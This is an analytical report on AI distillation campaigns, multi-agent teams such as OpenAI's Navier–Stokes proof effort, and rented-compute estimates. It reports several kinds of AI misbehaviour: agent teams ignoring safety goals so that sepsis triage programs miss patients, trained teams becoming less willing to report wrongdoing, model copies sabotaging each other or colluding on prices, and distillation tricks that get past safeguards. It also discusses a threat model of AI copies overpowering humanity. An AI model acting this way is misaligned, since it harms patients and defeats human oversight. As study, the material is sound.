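Some of these exchanges began as requests from real users rather than prompts written for training. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies and kept at least some of the replies as training data. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company.

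If the average exchange contained 2,000 tokens of output, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 300 billion tokens, only 2% of a 15-trillion-token training run. The developers were using Claude's output to add specialised examples on top of pretraining, not to replace it.

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), went further in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. They named six companies and described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. But the models they say DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1 include some, such as GPT-5, that came out after both and so could only have contributed to later versions.

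None of the three companies accused in February had responded when TechInformed reported on the claims. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce called the American accusations "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, quoted a former research head at SenseTime who described distillation as standard practice and the complaint as an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Fortune (2026) mentioned Anthropic's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement alongside the accusation.

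Distillation itself isn't illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, confirms that the practice is widespread in Chinese industry. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. But two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

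### What the student gains

The number of exchanges measures how much the developers took, not how much their models improved. The best evidence on that improvement comes from experiments in which the teacher model's owner also trained the student model.

*DeepSeek-R1* compares two ways of improving an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. A version trained with a long run of reinforcement learning on its own attempts solved 47.0% of the 2024 AIME problems. A version trained instead on about 800,000 examples from R1, a stronger model, solved 72.6% without any reinforcement learning of its own.

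Anthropic tested how much an outsider might gain by training a model on Claude's outputs. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. One trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%, which is 8.6 percentage points lower. The article doesn't give the student's score before distillation, so the total gain is unclear.

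Small amounts of data can be useful too. Reuters describes a project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to train a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. The researchers warned that relying on distillation would leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. Anthropic also reports significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the result is consistent with DeepSeek's.

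ByteDance's founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). This is indirect evidence that distillation saves time, since at least one major developer expected it to.

A student may also acquire dangerous skills without the teacher's safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, distilled models could help with dangerous biological or hacking tasks even when the training examples contained little about either subject, because they had learned to reason better in general. The teacher's refusals did not carry over. If the student's developer then publishes the weights, anyone can run as many copies as they have chips for.

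### Cutting off the teacher

Distillation requires access to the teacher model, which its owner can restrict. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that new measures have reduced the data distillers obtain by around 90 to 99%. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and newer models stop new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to extract the full reasoning. Anthropic also blocks suspicious requests and bans the accounts behind them. It says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, so a company that needs the money has a reason to screen its customers less carefully.

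When one company strengthens its defences against distillation, some of the distillation moves to other models. Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable after the model's safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. After Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their controls, many Chinese developers turned to Google's models, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. Developers can also distil open-weight models without using fraudulent accounts.

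### Tasks without a verifier

Without a teacher, the loop depends on the starting model and the verifier. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given many. Training made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, but slightly reduced the range of problems they could solve at all. Distillation, by contrast, expanded the range of problems the student model could solve.

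This limit may not be absolute. The Nvidia study *ProRL* (2025) trained a small model for longer and on more varied tasks, and it then solved some puzzles that the original model had failed on every attempt. Solving new problems this way seems to require much more training, and tasks that gradually lead up to them.

A weak verifier can also accept more wrong attempts than correct ones when correct ones are rare, just as false alarms outnumber real findings in a scan of mostly sound code. If a grader accepts 95% of correct attempts and 5% of wrong ones, but only one attempt in 100 is correct, 84% of the accepted attempts are wrong. Training on them would make those errors more common in later rounds.

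For essays, strategy or advice, developers can have a model write many drafts, revise them and keep those that another model rates highest, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests. The result then depends on the grader's judgement, and the model trained on these drafts may learn to score well with the grader instead of writing better. Developers without a frontier model of their own gain most from using someone else's to grade this kind of work, which helps explain why DeepSeek and Zhipu used Claude to grade answers.

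Filtering also takes inference. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges during ten days in June to Zhipu and found that Zhipu used most of them to clean up reasoning it had already extracted. For programming tasks, the developer also has to build a working copy of each project and run its tests on every attempt.

### Loss of variety

Models that train on their own output can also lose variety. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on text written by the previous one. The text got worse with each generation, and by the ninth, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

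When models train on the output of earlier models, rare kinds of sentence disappear first. If one in 1,000 of a model's sentences is of a certain kind, and the next model trains on 1,000 of them, there is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that it sees none of that kind. It is then unlikely to produce any itself, so the loss passes to every later generation.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They analysed a simple statistical model in which each generation adds random error. If every generation trains only on the output of the one before, the error after n generations is proportional to n. If the developer instead keeps all the earlier data, including the original human text, new output is an ever smaller part of the total, and the error is at most proportional to

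1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds 1.65. Experiments with small language models agreed, as their performance stayed stable when the data accumulated.

Collapse is therefore a poor reason to expect the loop to fail. Developers keep their human text, and a verifier adds outside information by rejecting wrong outputs. But a verifier doesn't restore variety. If a model solves most problems with one method, that method will supply most of the accepted solutions, and training will make it more dominant. This may partly explain why the original models in the study by Yue and colleagues solved more problems than the trained ones when both had many attempts.

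### How far a follower can get

Training is cheap for a developer who already has a good open-weight model and a set of examples. If the model has 32 billion parameters and the 800,000 examples average 8,000 tokens, one pass over them takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, or roughly 850 hours on one GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. By comparison, DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 2.7 million GPU-hours. A small company could pay for the smaller training run, and it doesn't have to pay for pretraining because it starts from weights that someone else has published.

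A single run of the teacher would achieve almost nothing here, since the student needs at least thousands of examples. Where software can check the answers, more runs of a weaker model can replace the teacher, but less effectively. In DeepSeek's comparison, this approach scored 47.0%, against 72.6% with the teacher. A follower with its own loop is usually limited by the supply of tasks that have the right difficulty and a reliable check, and one that distils by access to the teacher, rather than by chip time.

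Distillation seems to transfer short, checkable skills better than the ability to sustain long work. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro kept up with a Claude model on short hacking tasks, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did so early in a long attack, but neither could keep up over the whole attack. DeepSeek and Zhipu are both among the developers accused of distilling Claude. These tests can't separate the effect of distillation from other influences on the models, but they make it unlikely that copying outputs had closed the whole gap.

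A follower that depends on distillation also can't start until it has access to the teacher. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which are not open to the public. The companies that own such models can use them as teachers months before anyone else can, and they have more chips to run the same loop.

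## Ten thousand agents on one proof, and what tests of agent teams show

The owner of an unreleased model can use it to teach other models or put thousands of copies to work on a single problem. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of about 10,000 agents had proved that the equations for the motion of fluids can break down, settling a question that had been open for about 90 years. The agents exchanged millions of messages, so they worked as a team rather than independently. It is harder to say how much the size of the team mattered.

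### What the proof settled

For a fluid of constant density, the Navier–Stokes equations are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f, with ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction), and f is an outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The first equation is Newton's second law for a small piece of fluid, with acceleration on the left and forces on the right. The second means the fluid doesn't compress. A singularity, or blow-up, occurs if the speed somewhere grows without limit within a finite time. Viscosity tends to smooth the motion, so it was unclear whether this could happen to a fluid that starts moving smoothly.

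In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a proof of any of four statements:

- A: in unlimited space with no outside force, every smooth initial motion stays smooth forever.
- B: the same is true of a fluid whose motion repeats periodically in space.
- C: in unlimited space, there is a smooth initial motion and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution with finite energy lasts forever.
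- D: the same breakdown can happen in the periodic case.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves statements C and D. In the proof, a smooth force sets a still fluid moving. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin strand. The vortex's shrinking centre speeds up without limit, while the total energy stays finite. The proof does not settle A or B, because both concern a fluid with no outside force.

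When the equation includes a force, a mathematician can choose almost any motion u, put it into the equation and calculate the force f that would produce it. But if the motion blows up, the force usually does too, which makes the result worthless. The difficulty is finding a motion in which the terms that grow without limit cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had approached this by adding up infinitely many layers of motion, each harmless on its own, so that the sum blew up. But the combined force was not smooth enough to qualify for the prize. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's result relied heavily on their work, and that OpenAI's proof has no immediate practical consequences because real fluids consist of molecules.

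### Eighty-eight hours of work

On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. Since 28 August they had been training a new model, which was already significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and they decided to try it on every Millennium problem still open. They gave different groups of agents different variants of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove statement A or B, and others C or D. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group.

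The researchers also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that a fluid without viscosity can blow up even with no outside force. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They also switched the agents to a version of the model that had been trained further when it became available.

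The researchers later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. A group that had received these insights, with about 10,000 agents running at once, found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. If 10,000 agents ran for the whole 88 hours, each wrote on average

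130 billion ÷ (10,000 × 88 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 41 tokens per second.

This is an ordinary speed for a single stream of text, so the agents can't have spent much time waiting for one another. The true average speed may have been somewhat different, because some agents joined late. Each agent wrote about 13 million tokens and sent about 270 messages, or three an hour. That is about 48,000 tokens per message, so the agents mostly worked alone.

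Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. Willison (2026) calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the 300 billion output tokens for all the problems together would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, or $650 per agent.

### What the number of agents contributed

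At 41 tokens a second, one agent would need 100 years to write 130 billion tokens. Nobody knows how many of those tokens went into dead ends or repeated another agent's work, so we can't conclude that one agent would have needed 100 years to find the proof. OpenAI reports no attempt by a single agent and no comparison of teams of different sizes on the same task. Other groups working on Navier–Stokes didn't find the proof first, but some of them were trying to prove the opposite.

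The Euler result suggests that a strong model doesn't always need a huge team. A hundred agents took 50 hours to solve a problem that specialists had worked on for decades. That is 5,000 agent-hours, compared with 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. If they wrote at the same speed as the Navier–Stokes agents, they produced about 740 million tokens, which would cost about $37,000 at the price Willison used.

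People also contributed more than the phrase "10,000 autonomous agents" implies, and the team's success depended partly on their decisions. They chose the problem, noticed that the Euler proof made Navier–Stokes more promising, moved the agents to it and passed ideas between groups.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had meanwhile got close using the same general approach, with commercially available models and far fewer resources. They worked together for about a year, using Claude and Codex, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and had their breakthrough in mid-August. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. They released it with two related results about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, and said they had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version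 of Navier–Stokes. Their expertise may have replaced much of the search that OpenAI's agents did, though nobody has published how many tokens the pair used.

The two efforts led to a dispute over credit. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had learned of the research direction from his work with Alpöge, and whether their private Codex sessions had played a part, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair came first on the Euler equations with a force. It denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before publication, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

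Even on OpenAI's account, the rumour had an effect. Running a team of agents is expensive, and a rumour that someone has solved a problem is a good reason to spend the money on that problem. Willison compares this with computer security, where hearing that a program has an unpatched flaw can be enough for others to find it with agents.

So one run of the new model might have found the proof eventually, but it would almost certainly have taken much longer than 88 hours. Buckmaster and Alpöge's progress suggests that more runs of a weaker model might have found it with an expert's guidance, but no one has shown that they could do so alone. The scarce things were a model good enough for the missing step and a promising place to start. Computing power did not run out, and Lean made proofs easy to check. Human attention became scarce afterwards. Buckmaster called the first machine-written proof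 he received from Alpöge "the most horrendous I have ever read", and the two of them spent weeks turning such proofs into papers, one of which he still described as "AI slop".

### Teams and single agents with the same budget

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of using more tokens. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every configuration had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. In the simplest teams, the agents worked separately and software combined their results. In others, the agents exchanged messages as equals, reported to a coordinator, or did both.

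The results depended on the task. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent, which would raise a score of 30% to 54%. Separate agents can examine revenue, costs and competitors without waiting for one another. On a planning game in which every step depends on the last, every team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent. On web search, teams whose members talked as equals did 9.2% better.

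Teams also helped less as the single agent got better. Once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of a task's problems, adding agents tended to lower the score. With a fixed budget, every message takes tokens away from the work, and a good agent has less to gain from the messages. The 45% is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains little more than a third of the variation in the results, though the model picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations that Kim and colleagues had held back to test it. A single agent's success rate on an unsolved mathematical problem is well below the threshold, so the finding is consistent with a large team being useful there.

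Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, include this in a mathematical theory of teams. Suppose each of n agents makes an estimate, the errors have variance v, and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If ρ is 0.2, ten agents are worth about 3.6 independent ones, and 10,000 are worth about five. However many agents there are, they are never worth more than 1/ρ independent ones. This limit applies to teams that vote or average. A team searching for a proof needs only one member to succeed, since Lean can check the proof, but similar agents may still waste effort by trying the same ideas. OpenAI's researchers encouraged their groups to explore different approaches.

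Messages can cause errors too. Suppose that a team has many layers and each leader takes a majority vote of three reports from below. Each report is right with probability 1/2 + δ, where δ is small, and the leader misreads a share ε of the reports. The vote is then right with probability of about

1/2 + 1.5 × (1 − 2ε) × δ.

If ε is below one in six, the advantage over chance grows from layer to layer. Above one in six, it shrinks, and a tall enough hierarchy does no better than chance. Liu and colleagues prove that a sharp boundary of this kind also exists for groups of other sizes and for agents with shared errors. They tested it in simulations that follow the theory's assumptions, so real teams may not fit the theory as well.

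The most direct comparison comes from *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to train a model of 120 billion parameters to work in a team, with one reward for the whole team. One copy acted as chief executive and could hire up to eight specialists, all running on the same weights. They shared files and a message board, and a time limit made parallel work worthwhile.

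The trained team scored 39.0% on a set of very hard mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8% for the same model alone. The team did better on 12 of 16 tests, but its average gain across all 16 was only 3.6 percentage points, and it had no advantage on programming. With as many output tokens as the team, a single agent achieved about four fifths of the team's gain. Making eight independent attempts and then selecting the best did about as well as the team.

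The team's main advantage was speed. The researchers calculated that it reached a similar score about three times as fast as the single agent with the same number of tokens, and nearly twice as fast as the eight independent attempts. The team also needed the special training. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same arrangement without that training, each did worse on 12 of the 16 tests than it did alone.

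Nine agents worked three times as fast as one, which suggests that speed grows with the square root of the number of agents, though a single result is very little evidence for such a rule. If the rule held, 10,000 agents would be 100 times as fast as one, and a single agent would have needed about a year to find the Navier–Stokes proof that took them 88 hours. If the 10,000 agents wasted no effort, a single agent would have needed 100 years. The true figure could lie outside this range, because a single agent might never have thought of the right approach.

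Commercial models show a similar pattern. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on building web applications, both as single agents and as teams in which a lead agent could start others. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents. The scores of teams and single agents differed by a statistically significant amount in only one of the four comparisons, which used GPT-6 Sol at medium reasoning effort. Letting a single agent think for longer was often a reasonable alternative to using a team, as it was for Avalon-M1.

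### When agents depend on one another

Mathematicians can check a proof however the agents found it, but a large program has thousands of parts that must fit together. In early 2026, the coding company Cursor had agents build a web browser. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a first attempt in which all agents were equals. Each consulted a shared file, chose a task and locked the file while updating it, so that no two agents took the same task. But agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, and 20 of them got through only as much work as two or three. Removing the locks did not solve the problem, because the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took charge of the whole project.

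Cursor then gave the agents different roles. Planners studied the code, created tasks, and could start further planners for particular areas. Workers each completed one task without consulting the others. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. Willison (2026) reports in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* that agents organized this way worked for a week without human direction, with about 2,000 running at the peak. Most of their changes did not conflict, because the planners had divided the work well.

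The agents produced more than a million lines of code and a browser that could display Wikipedia, though slowly. They had switched off JavaScript, the language that makes most modern pages interactive, because their version wasn't ready. They also used some existing software for parts they could have written themselves. Lin let them introduce small errors because checking that every change worked would have made them wait for one another. He never meant the browser for real use. Without a comparison with a smaller team, we can't tell how much the last thousand agents added.

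A team of agents can process far more text than it keeps in the finished work. Cursor's agents used trillions of tokens. At ten tokens a line, the finished code is only about 10 million tokens, so the agents processed at least 100,000 tokens for each one that remained. In a demonstration of one part of the system, they read about 25 tokens for every token they wrote. OpenAI's figure of 130 billion counts only output, so its agents probably processed far more tokens in total.

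Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compared teams of 10 to 80 agents that had 12 hours to write a computer game. Larger teams merged a smaller share of their changes into the final program. The drop was steepest for two older models, whose agents abandoned many changes because of conflicts with other agents' work. Agents running two newer models avoided conflicts by rarely editing one another's files. Only agents running the newest model, Sonnet 5, shared files and still merged most of their changes. All the games were bad, so better coordination didn't make up for the models' poor judgement of what people enjoy.

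In the same study, 45 agents searched 15 software projects for vulnerabilities and reviewed one another's findings. This task is much easier to divide. A team using Claude Mythos Preview found 266 vulnerabilities with 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million. About half of the team's findings were in parts of the code where the independent agents had not been told to look. In the parts that both searched, finding each vulnerability took both groups a similar number of tokens. A team of the same size using the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 found 41, so the choice of model mattered more than whether the agents cooperated.

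Agents can also fail to pool what they know. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong one, but each agent also had facts of its own that pointed to the right one. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups using other models 17 to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Dividing information among agents can therefore make a decision worse, even if every agent has enough tokens.

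Some of these burdens grow quickly with the number of agents. A team of 10,000 has about 50 million possible pairs. If the 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes had averaged 200 tokens and every agent had read them all, each agent would have read 540 million tokens, about 40 times as many as it wrote. A team of this size therefore has to filter its messages or divide into smaller units.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for the most efficient team size by having 1 to 32 agents build web applications. The number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents and then rose. But the total number of tokens used to build the same application rose with every agent added, so one agent used the fewest. Eight is therefore the best size only if the extra agents save enough time or improve the result.

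### When no agent is responsible for safety

Dividing work among agents can also remove a safeguard that a single agent provides. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave single agents and teams the same tasks. In each task, a safety goal conflicted with a business goal. Each team had one project manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost below about $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and staying within the budget. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis.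 Catching 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even with no false alarms, while an average of $1,000 would allow treatment for only 14 patients.

With Claude Mythos Preview, programs written by teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than programs written by a single agent. The gap was 59 percentage points, or about 16 or 17 more missed patients in the test group. It was about 35 points with two other recent models but only 1 to 5 points with Sonnet 4.6 and the older Opus 4.1. On another task, Mythos had the smallest gap of all, so stronger models don't always make less safe teams. An operator can't use tests of a single agent to predict how safe a team will be.

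Srinivasan and colleagues found that diffusion of responsibility accounted for much of the gap. Psychologists use the term for when each person in a group leaves it to someone else to help. Programmer agents assigned one part of the system often didn't test the whole, so they never saw that it missed patients. Those that did see it were more likely than a single agent to ignore the problem, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. Each was following its instructions, and developers usually want agents to stay within their assigned task.

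A group chat and mutual review did not reliably help. The most effective change was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file. With all five models, this brought the teams back to the level of a single agent. The remedy is easy to apply, but someone has to know in advance which goal might otherwise be nobody's responsibility. The experiment also assumes that the single agent's choice is correct, which is reasonable for sepsis but less clearly so when two ordinary business aims conflict.

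Training agents as a team may also make them less likely to report wrongdoing to people outside the team. As Avalon-M1's training progressed, its agents became less likely to do so in two of three test scenarios, including one about a cyberattack, though they still refused almost every harmful request. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because the training never rewarded such reports, but they did not test this explanation.

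### Could sheer numbers overpower humanity?

In a 2022 essay called *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI systems wouldn't have to be more intelligent than people to overpower them. Whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. If those copies shared a goal that conflicted with human interests, they could earn money, recruit human allies and secure computers that people couldn't switch off.

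Only an enormous training run would use enough computation to run hundreds of millions of copies for a year. The training run in the earlier example, on 15 trillion tokens, used enough to run about 28,500. If training took 10³⁰ operations and each copy needed 10¹⁴ operations a second, the same computation would run about 320 million copies for a year. A developer may also have many more chips than it used for one training run, but it would lose that advantage if copies needed to think at length for each task.

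The copies would also have to do the relevant work as well as humans do. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judges that the model is still far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers. Adding copies would not close that gap if they all lacked the same skill.

Diminishing returns weaken the argument less than one might expect. Suppose the output of n copies on a joint task grows as nᵃ. If a is 0.5, as the Avalon-M1 result would suggest, 300 million copies achieve as much as about 17,000 could if they lost no effort to coordination. If a is 0.8, they achieve as much as 6 million. Nobody has measured a for teams of this size, and the conclusion depends on it more than on any other number here. But much of what Karnofsky describes consists of separate tasks, such as breaking into many companies or running many false identities, where copies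 have little to coordinate and their results add up. Human societies also lose a lot of effort to coordination, so AI systems would only need to coordinate about as well as their opponents do.

It is less clear that the copies would act together. When Anthropic gave three copies of one model conflicting instructions for the same software, they began to sabotage one another, in some cases with programs that found and stopped the others' work. Many runs ended in a truce, including nearly all of those with Mythos 5, but the experiment shows that identical weights do not guarantee a common goal. In a pricing game, by contrast, copies that were each told to maximise their own profit kept prices high together, even after the researchers removed every direct means of communication. Similar agents in similar situations tend to make the same choice, so they may be able to cooperate without planning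 to.

If almost any plan needed millions of people, some would refuse to take part and some would report it. Copies of a model are so similar that if one would turn against its operators in a certain situation, most of the others probably would too. But they would also share weaknesses, so a test that exposes one copy, or a trick that stops it, would probably work on the rest.

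## What ten thousand rented chips could run: a worked estimate

Karnofsky's argument is about the chips used for the largest training runs, which only a few companies have. If AI investment fell, companies that had committed to servers they no longer needed could rent them to anyone who would pay, giving many more people access to smaller stocks of chips. Ten thousand chips is a convenient number for estimating what this wider access would add.

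### What a chip costs to rent

There was no glut of chips for rent in early December 2026. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, cites two rental price indexes for the B200, a recent Nvidia data-centre chip. Ornn, a company that tracks computing prices, put the rent at $8.92 an hour, up from $6.38 three months earlier. The research firm SemiAnalysis put it at $6.62, up from $5.52. At those prices, renting 10,000 B200s would cost between $1.6 million and $2.1 million a day.

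Older chips are much cheaper to rent. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median posted price in November of $1.60 an hour for chips launched between 2020 and 2023, such as the H100, and $1.06 for those launched earlier. The median for the newest chips had risen from $2.12 to $5.45 in two years.

The average rent for an H100 fell 58%, from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, according to SemiAnalysis's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The B200 now rents for $6.62 an hour on SemiAnalysis's index. If a glut cut that rent by 58% too, renting 10,000 B200s would cost about $670,000 a day.

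### Tokens a day

The number of tokens a stock of chips can process is

tokens a day = chips × tokens per second per chip × 86,400 × share of time in use,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Ten thousand chips that each process 1,000 tokens a second and are in use half the time get through 432 billion tokens a day.

That speed is realistic for a large open-weight model on a chip that is no longer the newest. SemiAnalysis's *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982 tokens a second per chip, with each stream running at 50 tokens a second. For a newer and larger model, SemiAnalysis's *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* reports 1,599 tokens a second per chip. At that speed, the total rises to 691 billion tokens a day.

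These speeds count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. Each test request had about 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write, so only about 178 of the 1,599 tokens are output. That is enough for three or four streams per chip, or about 36,000 streams on 10,000 fully loaded chips. (One copy of a model this size needs several linked chips, but many streams share it.)

The chips reach such speeds only when they handle many requests at once. The cloud company Lambda ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on a server with eight B200s and gave it 32 requests at a time. The server processed 4,561 tokens a second, or 570 per chip, about a third of SemiAnalysis's figure.

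The next table shows how the total changes with other assumptions. The additional speeds come from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs H100*, *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100* and *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B200 vs H200*. The chips are in use half the time unless the table gives another share.

| Model, chip and conditions | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens a day, 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro on B200, 50 tokens a second per stream | 1,599 | 691 billion |
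| The same, in use 90% of the time | 1,599 | 1.2 trillion |
| V4 Pro on B200, 75 per stream, other software | 2,742 | 1.2 trillion |
| V4 Pro on B200, 200 per stream | 208 | 90 billion |
| R1 on H100, 45 per stream | 739 | 319 billion |
| R1 on B200, 45 per stream | 5,215 | 2.3 trillion |
| GPT-OSS-120b on H100, 50 per stream | 8,973 | 3.9 trillion |
| V4 Pro on B200, coding agents, 91 per stream | 43,743 | 18.9 trillion |

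The same number of chips can process anywhere from 90 billion to 18.9 trillion tokens a day, so it is hard to judge what they can do from their number alone. Running each stream faster reduces the total, and speed matters for a single long task but not for scanning files overnight. The total also depends on the software. With a different program, the B200s processed more tokens at 75 tokens a second per stream than they had at 50, so the estimate of 691 billion tokens a day is probably too low for an operator who sets the system up well.

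The last row isn't comparable with the others because an agent resends its whole history with every request, so the 18.9 trillion tokens count the same text many times. The chips mostly fetch stored results for that repeated text instead of computing them again. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* reports an even higher speed for agents of 71,955 tokens a second on the newer B300 chip.

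### Scans, personas and readers

To convert these totals into work, we need to know how many tokens each job takes. A persona in the earlier example used 60,000 tokens a day, and a person's 1,000 public posts came to 100,000 tokens. The FreeBSD kernel scan must have used fewer than 500 million tokens, because Fort spent less than $100 on two kernel scans and all his tests, and GPT-5.4-nano cost at least $0.20 per million tokens.

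| Job | Tokens each | Per day with V4 Pro on B200s | Per day with GPT-OSS-120b on H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan of the FreeBSD kernel | 500 million | 1,400 | 7,800 |
| One persona for one day | 60,000 | 11.5 million | 65 million |
| Reading one person's posts | 100,000 | 6.9 million | 39 million |

With the small model, the chips could read the public posts of a country of 340 million people in about nine days. Few of the other jobs would be useful in such numbers. If 300 reports remained after each kernel scan, 7,800 scans a day would produce 2.3 million reports, and nobody could check them all. An operator would have to register 65 million accounts to use all the personas. At $2 each, the accounts would cost $130 million, nearly 200 times the daily rent of the chips at $2.80 per chip per hour.

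The last row of the earlier table is the one that applies to agents. AISI's attacks on simulated networks used up to 100 million tokens each, and it estimated that such a run would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, or about one cent per million tokens. That price only makes sense if most of the tokens are repeated history. Ten thousand B200s could make about 190,000 of these attempts a day.

V4-Pro usually stalled early in the attacks, so almost all of the attempts might fail. If one in 10,000 succeeded, that would still be 19 a day, but only against networks as poorly defended as AISI's. AISI also cites MirrorCode, a test in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. The chips could process enough tokens for 19,000 such attempts a day, although an open-weight model might not get as far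 with the same number of tokens.

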